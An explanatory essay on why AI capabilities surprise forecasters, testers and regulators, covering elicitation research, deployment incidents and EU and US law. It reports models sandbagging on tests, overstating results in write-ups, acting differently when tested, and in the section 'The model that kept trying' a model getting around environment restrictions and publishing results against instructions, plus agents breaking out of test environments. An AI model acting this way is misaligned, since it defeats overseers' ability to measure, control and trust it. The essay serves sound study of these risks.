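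Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated progress in mathematics, even though the tournament took place mostly after Minerva's result. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median domain expert expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

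These failures are partly correlated, since several of the questions concerned mathematics or tests whose scores rise together. Someone who underestimates language models in general will get all of them wrong. Bill Gates also expected slower progress on the biology exam. OpenAI later reported that even GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, scored 4 out of 5 on that exam.

### Forecasting when the pace changes

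All these methods assume that the future will resemble the past in some way, and AI that helps develop its successors could make that assumption false. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR objected that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It also found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

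Six months later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If that pace continues, a forecaster who relies on the earlier trend will predict about half of the next year's progress.

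METR is independent of Anthropic and had access to evidence other outsiders lack. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The estimate covers only one company and only tasks with a clear goal.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, moved its forecasts much earlier the same month. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its authors expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab,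 so the new dates are not independent confirmation that progress has accelerated. Because one revision moved the dates this far, another could move them again, earlier or later.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself the target of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI says it met the goal by its own measures, though more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. Meeting this target is weaker evidence of foresight than an accurate prediction about somebody else's model, because OpenAI chose the definition, worked towards the target and judged the result. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

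Models can also do less than expected. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

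Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's because METR measured progress on tasks with a clear goal, while Epoch AI asked for a new idea. A forecaster who assumed that these two abilities would improve together would have expected far more than 15%.

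## Why do unanticipated capabilities make safety testing harder?

Because nobody can reliably forecast which skills a new model will have, developers look for dangerous ones by testing the finished model. If the model completes a dangerous task, it has the skill. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have worded the request badly, stopped too early or left out a tool it needed.

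*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the skill itself. For example, a tester may ask a model to translate French words like a professional translator, but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. One successful prompt proves that a model possesses a skill, but to prove that it does not, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt.

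Even for a single prompt, repeated failure does not prove that a model cannot do a task. A model with a true success rate of 3% has about a one in twenty chance of failing 100 times in a row, so a tester who sees 100 failures cannot confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would expect about nine successes. More test attempts reduce this uncertainty, but only for the prompt, tools and time limit that the tester chose.

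A test can also be too easy. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), no public benchmark was hard enough to measure how well Claude Mythos Preview could exploit software flaws when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. ExploitBench, which came out within weeks, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, so a benchmark that stopped there would have made them look equally capable. Mythos Preview also took control of the program in 21 cases. No other model did this with the same set-up, though one did it twice with the help of proprietary software. By September, less than half a year after ExploitBench came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, so it was no longer hard enough either.

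In that case, people at least knew which skill to measure, but people can't write a test for a skill that no one has imagined. For example, a safety test for a video generator would probably not have included mazes, which Veo 3 turned out to be able to solve.

### How much more can a finished model do?

Users can improve a model after its developer has finished testing it, by giving it tools, better prompts or a little extra training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on a common scale. Suppose a model trained with C units of computation scores 40% on a test, and access to a web browser raises its score to 50%. If a model without the browser would need C′ units of training to score 50%, then

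compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the browser helped as much as five times the training computation would have. Some of their estimates are:

| Addition to the model | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
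| Written step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on explanations from a stronger model | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Toolformer, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters, but it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the additions in the survey had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original. Improving a leading model is therefore affordable for far more people than the few companies that can train one. Larger models often benefited more than small ones, so a developer who relies on experience with an older model may underestimate what users will get the next one to do.

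Individual estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on the papers that introduced the methods, whose writers had reason to choose flattering tests. A very high gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test. One estimate, for mathematical fine-tuning combined with a vote among many answers, was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues regard some of these figures as implausible. They also expect the benefits of several additions to overlap, so multiplying the gains together would overstate their combined effect.

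A model's test results also depend on how long it gets to work on each problem. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave leading models far more tokens than published tests usually allow and let them submit several answers. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which collects expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores by 11.9 points. In a set of security challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

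On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. A limit that was generous for one model may therefore be too low to show much of what its successor can do. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems and the gain varied widely between models. They also credited each model with its best answer, and in half of the runs on the non-security tests they told it whether an answer was right. Someone attacking a computer system can usually see whether the attack worked, but a student or a doctor often has no such check.

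*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain AI agent tasks, differences in elicitation affected results much more than the model version did. On that evidence, a score is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the prompts, tools and limits used in the test.

### Can testers recover a skill that someone has hidden?

To test how well elicitation works, researchers need a model with a skill they know it has. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

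Further training worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model so little to learn from. When no good demonstrations were available, reinforcement learning often worked, as long as the testers could recognise a good answer and the model's early attempts were not too poor. Results were worse when many demonstrations were wrong. That is a problem for testing skills beyond human ability, since people may be unable to demonstrate them correctly.

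*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models. After 160 hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal workings, it judged only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that did not sandbag.

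The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They still judged only two of the five correctly, which was worse than chance. Training on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, but honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This ambiguity matters less to a safety tester who only wants to know what the model can do, since in either case the improvement shows that it can do more than the first test suggested.

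*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal reason why fine-tuning can reveal capabilities that questions cannot. If a model perfectly imitates a weaker one, both give the same answers, so no set of questions can distinguish them. Fine-tuning changes the model and can break the imitation.

These results may be too encouraging. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a skill researchers have locked with a password may be easier to recover than one hidden for other reasons, and their contest involved only one team of testers. In both studies, the testers also knew which tasks to try. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations of one locked skill could unlock others, so testers might be able to recover skills they have not thought of. In the later contest, however, demonstrations of tasks on which a model was already performing as well as it could did not unlock the skills it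 was hiding on other tasks. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) warns that its models may do so more often than the company believes.

### The model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to a general-purpose model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model then behaved in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured.

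Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction in their working environment, but this model often tried to get around it. In one case it spent about an hour getting past a barrier where earlier models had stopped, then posted its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. A half-hour test would have recorded that the barrier held. In other cases, each of the model's actions looked acceptable by itself, but together they led to something nobody would have approved.

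The failures involved both the model's ability to get around restrictions and its tendency to try. Long sessions gave it more opportunities to do so.

OpenAI paused access. Its staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. They also built a monitor that follows the whole session, instead of judging one action at a time, and can stop the work and alert the user. When they replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

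OpenAI concludes that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests, so they should treat early, limited use as part of testing. The case supports that conclusion, though OpenAI gives no figures for how often the failures occurred or how many the monitor caught. The replays used only a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved, so they are weak evidence about new kinds of failure. Pausing also could not undo everything, because other people had already used the model's published results in their own work by the time OpenAI withdrew them.

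A small release mainly reveals common problems. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of showing it, while a million sessions would produce about ten cases. This fits Dario Amodei's remark that a model has to be deployed to a million people before some of its capabilities are discovered. A wider release reveals more problems, but it also exposes more people to whatever the company missed.

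Anthropic released Mythos Preview in stages too. Companies often take some reassurance from how their earlier models behaved, but Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives that record less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than the previous model. The company also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors made this model significantly dangerous, but wrote that the same standard of work would be insufficient for more capable models.

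### A threshold needs a name

The safety frameworks of several leading developers set capability thresholds, which require the company to take certain precautions if a model reaches a given level in a particular skill. Each threshold needs a named skill and a way to measure it, so a framework requires no precautions for a skill it doesn't name, however good the model is at it. Anthropic's framework, for example, did not require the restrictions on Mythos Preview.

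Since a test shows only the least that a model can do, developers can leave a margin by acting at a score below the one they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 rules, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached a threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Suppose that a test score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training computation. New tools that help as much as a 20-fold increase would then add 13 points, so a developer who considers 60% dangerous should act at 47%. But nobody knows in advance how much a later addition will raise the score, and a margin on a biology test doesn't protect against a surprise in another field.

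Companies can also test again and revise their thresholds. Anthropic put three new versions of its framework, which it describes as voluntary, into effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. By August it had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, according to its risk report. Revisions let a company add a skill it had overlooked, but they also let it change a threshold its models are about to cross, so outsiders need to see what has changed. Anthropic publishes each new version with the changes marked.

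In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research before observing the result that the threshold describes. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company's policy lets either of two conditions meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

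The second condition applies if Anthropic either observes or expects such a doubling. In a securities filing on November 10, the company wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had published a report saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the report was about a single model, while the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

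Expectations matter because test scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind it is finished. Zinner notes that Anthropic warned in its first filing, in October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened.

Even the past pace was hard to judge. In August, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) arrived at 1.97 using figures from a private version of the same report, as Zinner recounts. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

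Acting on a forecast can give a company time to prepare, but the forecast is hard for anyone else to check. The filing did not say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the company had kept METR from publishing some of its forecasts. Forecasting also works only for a quantity that somebody is already tracking. Anthropic could extend a trend in its own rate of progress, but no company can do that for a skill it has not thought of.

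### Do developers find most of what matters?

Events in 2026 partly support a more optimistic view. Anthropic had no suitable public benchmark for Mythos Preview's security skill, but discovered it before release by asking the model to look for new flaws in real software. OpenAI caught the failures of its long-running model while few people had access to it. The usual token limits are also often adequate. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on two software-engineering benchmarks and a medical one, much higher limits added no more than 1.3 points on average.

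Trends can also give warning. Cheng and colleagues describe a test in which models attack simulated copies of smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money. The total value that Anthropic's models could steal doubled every 1.1 months on average before Claude Opus 4.5, and has doubled every 0.7 months since. Anyone who followed those figures would have expected a large improvement from the next model. However, a few valuable targets can strongly affect the total. The updated test had only 12 contracts, and Mythos Preview's total of $35 million was about 75% above the next-highest total, largely because it was the only model to succeed against all 12.

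Broad testing also helps because a general improvement in reasoning or programming raises many scores at once, which gives a developer reason to look harder even if no test covers the new skill. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends adding a few long, realistic tasks in which testers clear away incidental obstacles to see the best a model can do. It also points out that benchmarks can overstate ability because they resemble the kind of task that suits reinforcement learning. A poor test can therefore raise a false alarm as well as hide a danger.

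These methods probably find most capabilities that are close to ones people already measure. Nobody can count how many others they miss, because undiscovered capabilities are not recorded anywhere. Outside researchers documented GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning only after its release, and Google DeepMind's own researchers documented Veo 3's ability to solve mazes only after that model was on sale. Both abilities were harmless, but dangerous ones may be no easier to find.

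How serious it is to miss a capability depends on how the company releases the model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, staff can watch how people use it, add safeguards or withdraw it, as OpenAI did. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy and retrain the model, and the company cannot take it back. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers of open models should do elicitation testing before release. It also asks every developer to report test results as a lower bound on what the model can do and to disclose how it obtained them. It considers restricted access a reasonable precaution when a company cannot tell how much more other people will get out of its model.

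## How can laws and plans allow for capabilities nobody foresaw?

Lawmakers have much the same problem as testers, because product law also depends on foresight. A manufacturer normally states what its product is for, and courts and regulators ask whether it is safe for that use and for other uses the manufacturer could have foreseen. A kettle, for example, has to hold boiling water and survive a knock, but nobody checks it for abilities unrelated to boiling water.

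### A product without a purpose

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, takes this approach to most AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definitions. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means other uses that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Many of the Act's strictest duties apply to systems intended for high-risk purposes, such as choosing whom to hire.

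A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer may not know everything it can do. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, compared regulating such models under the Act to "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole". Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers were already trying to limit their legal exposure by banning high-risk uses in their terms. In the article's hypothetical example, Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant. A company whose staff do so anyway would be changing the assistant's intended purpose, and could become the legal provider of a high-risk system without realising it. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, an amendment postponed the start of the high-risk duties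 in this example to December 2, 2027.

Microsoft could ban screening applications because somebody had foreseen that use. A statement of purpose is much less useful against a skill nobody has imagined, such as Veo 3's ability to solve mazes. Users also find ways around a provider's limits. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* points out that creative prompts can draw unintended responses from a model despite the safeguards its provider added to comply with the law.

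### Counting computation instead

EU lawmakers therefore wrote separate rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, the Act defines these as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

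The EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety and other interests. Because it includes "actual" harm, it allows for harm that nobody foresaw, but only once that harm has happened.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is about 32 times the computation used for GPT-3 and four times that used for PaLM. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas it cannot reliably forecast the model's skills. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

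The threshold takes little account of later improvements. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and somebody then adds tools that help as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. On tasks that suit the tools, the model performs like one trained with 10²⁵ operations, though its training computation has hardly changed. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, and its guidance on AI agents says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, but this depends on somebody noticing the improvement.

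The first real test of these rules concerns events inside the companies. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

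Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. In September, a spokesman had said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

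The Act may not cover these incidents, as Euronews pointed out in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. One of its explanatory passages can be read either way. It says that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties, but also that the Act should not cover models used solely for research before their release. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The exemption matters here because developers often discover unanticipated capabilities during testing. One possible way around it, mentioned in Stanciuc's report, is to treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

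### A defect that nobody could have found

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets rules for compensating people harmed by defective products. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. To decide this, courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to learn or acquire new features after release.

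An unexpected capability is not a defect in itself. If it makes the product unsafe, the manufacturer can still escape liability through the development-risk defence, by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The previous directive contained a similar defence, and the European Court of Justice held in 1997 that it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the particular manufacturer knew. A developer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that it did not foresee the capability.

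The prompt "Let's think step by step" shows how hard this test could be to apply to AI. Before 2022, no paper had reported how that sentence affected text-davinci-002's answers, but anyone with access to the model could have found out in an afternoon. If a similar sentence made a model give dangerous medical advice, the injured person could argue that discovering the defect required no new science. The developer could answer that nobody can try every sentence. Courts have not settled the question.

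The directive makes the defence harder to use for products that stay under the manufacturer's control, because knowledge gained while they are under that control counts too. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, this includes discoveries made after release. EU countries can also remove the defence in some circumstances, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old rules. However, only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it would not help a company whose network a model had hacked.

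A draft American bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Such a rule gives developers a reason to look for unknown capabilities even when no regulator has named them. It could also discourage useful releases if companies cannot estimate, or insure against, what they might owe.

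### Rules that need no list of skills

American states have relied more on requiring companies to disclose what they do. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the laws of California, New York and Illinois have enough in common to serve as a model for Congress, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements. The table also includes the access the federal government sought in June 2026.

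| Tool | Example | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force since January 2026 in California; from January 2027 in New York |
| Incident report | The same two laws | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Independent audit | Illinois's SB 315 | Every year from 2028 |
| Government access before release | Federal executive order, voluntary | Up to 30 days before release |

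Incident reporting requires the least foresight, because developers report an event whichever capability caused it. When one developer reports an unexpected problem, others can test for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends incident reports in addition to checks before release. It gives the example of people gaining unauthorised access to Mythos, which no test of the model's capabilities would have prevented.

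Deciding what counts as an incident is the hard part. California's law mainly covers events that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, so a risk must still be foreseeable to count. Defining incidents has also proved difficult in computer security. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

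Published frameworks let outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, but the company chooses which capabilities to name. An independent auditor can question that choice and ask how hard the company looked for others, though an auditor who uses the same benchmarks as the company will probably miss the same capabilities.

Government evaluators can know things that a company doesn't, including classified information about weapons, but they have less time than the developer and may have fewer staff. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of a proposed federal framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity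 to keep up.

Congress has considered tougher measures since the summer. A House bill proposed in June would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). In July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue in testing, lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). By September, OpenAI itself was asking Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

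Hashim and colleagues compare the three main bills as they stood in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state law in three specific areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even staff use them.

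The SAFE AI Act is the best suited of the three to unanticipated capabilities because evaluators inside a company could see a surprising result as soon as its own researchers did. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. ExploitBench, the security benchmark introduced soon after Mythos Preview, went from hard to solved in less than six months.

### Nineteen days without two models

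In June 2026 the US government showed how it might act without such a law. That month's executive order called for the voluntary access described above and said that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

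Export controls exist to limit what companies send abroad, so officials were improvising when they used them to take a model off the market. They could act quickly because they did not need a law that named the relevant skill or a finished set of tests. The same power might prevent serious harm if a newly released model turned out to be dangerous.

The disadvantage is that companies and customers cannot plan for rules they have not seen. A hospital or bank that had built a service on one of the withdrawn models would have lost it for nearly three weeks and had no way to tell what might cause another withdrawal. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the government overreacted or acted just in time.

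Senators asked the administration in August to explain its policy within 30 days (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They wanted the main answer to be public but allowed for a classified annex. They argued that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use American models while letting the government act quickly against real risks, and that this required a law. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the current approach into law. That would at least give developers a procedure to follow.

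### Gates's seven steps

Bill Gates, whom AI had surprised several times by then, sent his own proposals to Congress on December 4, 2026. His letter covers the first hundred days of the session that begins in January. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, lists the seven steps in his order, and other reports add detail:

1. Members of Congress and their staff should use AI in their own work, for example to summarise bills and analyse budgets.
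2. Congress should fund trials of AI in public services that can start within 6 to 12 months, and keep human help for people who need it.
3. A single office in the executive branch should direct AI policy across federal agencies.
4. The government should track job losses better, pay for retraining now and change tax rules to favour employing people over automation.
5. Developers should share safety evaluations before releasing their most advanced models and report incidents in a standard way, under regulators with the power to enforce restrictions.
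6. Federal standards should protect children who use AI companions, with age checks and a ban on designs meant to replace human relationships.
7. The country should strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks, including an early warning system that uses AI.

The fifth step is the most relevant to unanticipated capabilities. The evaluations would cover biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026). These priorities are reasonable, but an evaluation limited to them could miss a danger in a fourth field. Standard incident reports would help fill this gap. If every company describes events in the same terms, an agency can notice that two apparently unrelated accidents involved the same new skill.

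Fried (2026) reports in *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now* that Gates would also prohibit companies from releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. In practice, this would stop developers from publishing the weights of such models. Developers could then still withdraw a model after a bad surprise, but outside researchers would find it harder to study and improve the most capable ones. Congress would have to decide what "sufficiently powerful" means, and a threshold based on known skills or on computation would have the weaknesses already described.

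The third and seventh steps would help even if no test found the danger. Gates complains that it is often unclear who leads America's defence against cyberattacks or bioterrorism, according to *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026). One office with clear responsibility could respond to a kind of attack nobody had planned for. An early warning system could detect a disease outbreak even if nobody knew which model, if any, had helped to cause it.

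### Plans that go out of date

Employers, schools and security agencies also have to make plans. The simplest way is to list what AI can do now and divide the work accordingly, but the list may soon be out of date. A warehouse manager who relied on Anthropic's July 2026 report about humanoid robots would have had to revise the plan in November, after Artificial Analysis published its tests. A manager who then expected robots to do everything would also have been wrong, since the models still failed at most of the housework.

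A plan will last longer if it is based on the work to be done. An employer can decide which mistakes would be serious, who has to check for them, and what result in the company's own trials would justify giving AI more of the job. These decisions stay useful when a new model arrives, because staff can repeat the trial instead of rewriting the plan. Making them takes more effort than writing a list, and small firms may not be able to afford many trials.

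Gates wants governments to prepare for job losses in a similar way, before they know which jobs will go. "If you wait until the effect is much larger, it will be too late," he writes in the letter, quoted in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026). Better tracking of the job market is useful whichever occupations AI affects. Retraining is riskier because a course takes months or years and may prepare people for work that AI can do by the time they finish.

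A school rule that bans chatbots from writing essays does not cover a model that can analyse the data from a science project or turn a pupil's notes into a video. A teacher could instead specify which part of the work pupils must be able to do themselves and have them demonstrate it in class. That rule would still work when new models arrive, although it takes up lesson time. Gates goes further and suggests that society might reserve some jobs, including teaching, for people. Such a decision would apply whatever models could do, even if they taught better than people.

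Security agencies have to plan furthest ahead, because old systems take years to replace. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive US government communications, urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineers can prepare for such news by building systems that can switch encryption methods without a complete redesign. This costs money even if the original method never fails, but engineers do not have to guess which method AI will weaken.

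### Precaution or resilience?

Much of the disagreement about policy is about what to do while the next model's capabilities are unknown. Supporters of precaution want developers to show that a model is safe enough before they release it, and sometimes before they build it. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that outsiders cannot see what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments.

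Some proposals go further. Fried reports that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause in developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risks. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. This limit would not require a list of dangerous skills. If capabilities grow more slowly from one model to the next, fewer surprises should arrive at once, and testers will have more time to find them.

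Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products, and each stage has its own delays. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organisations demand evidence that a system is reliable. Society would then have time to observe problems and respond.

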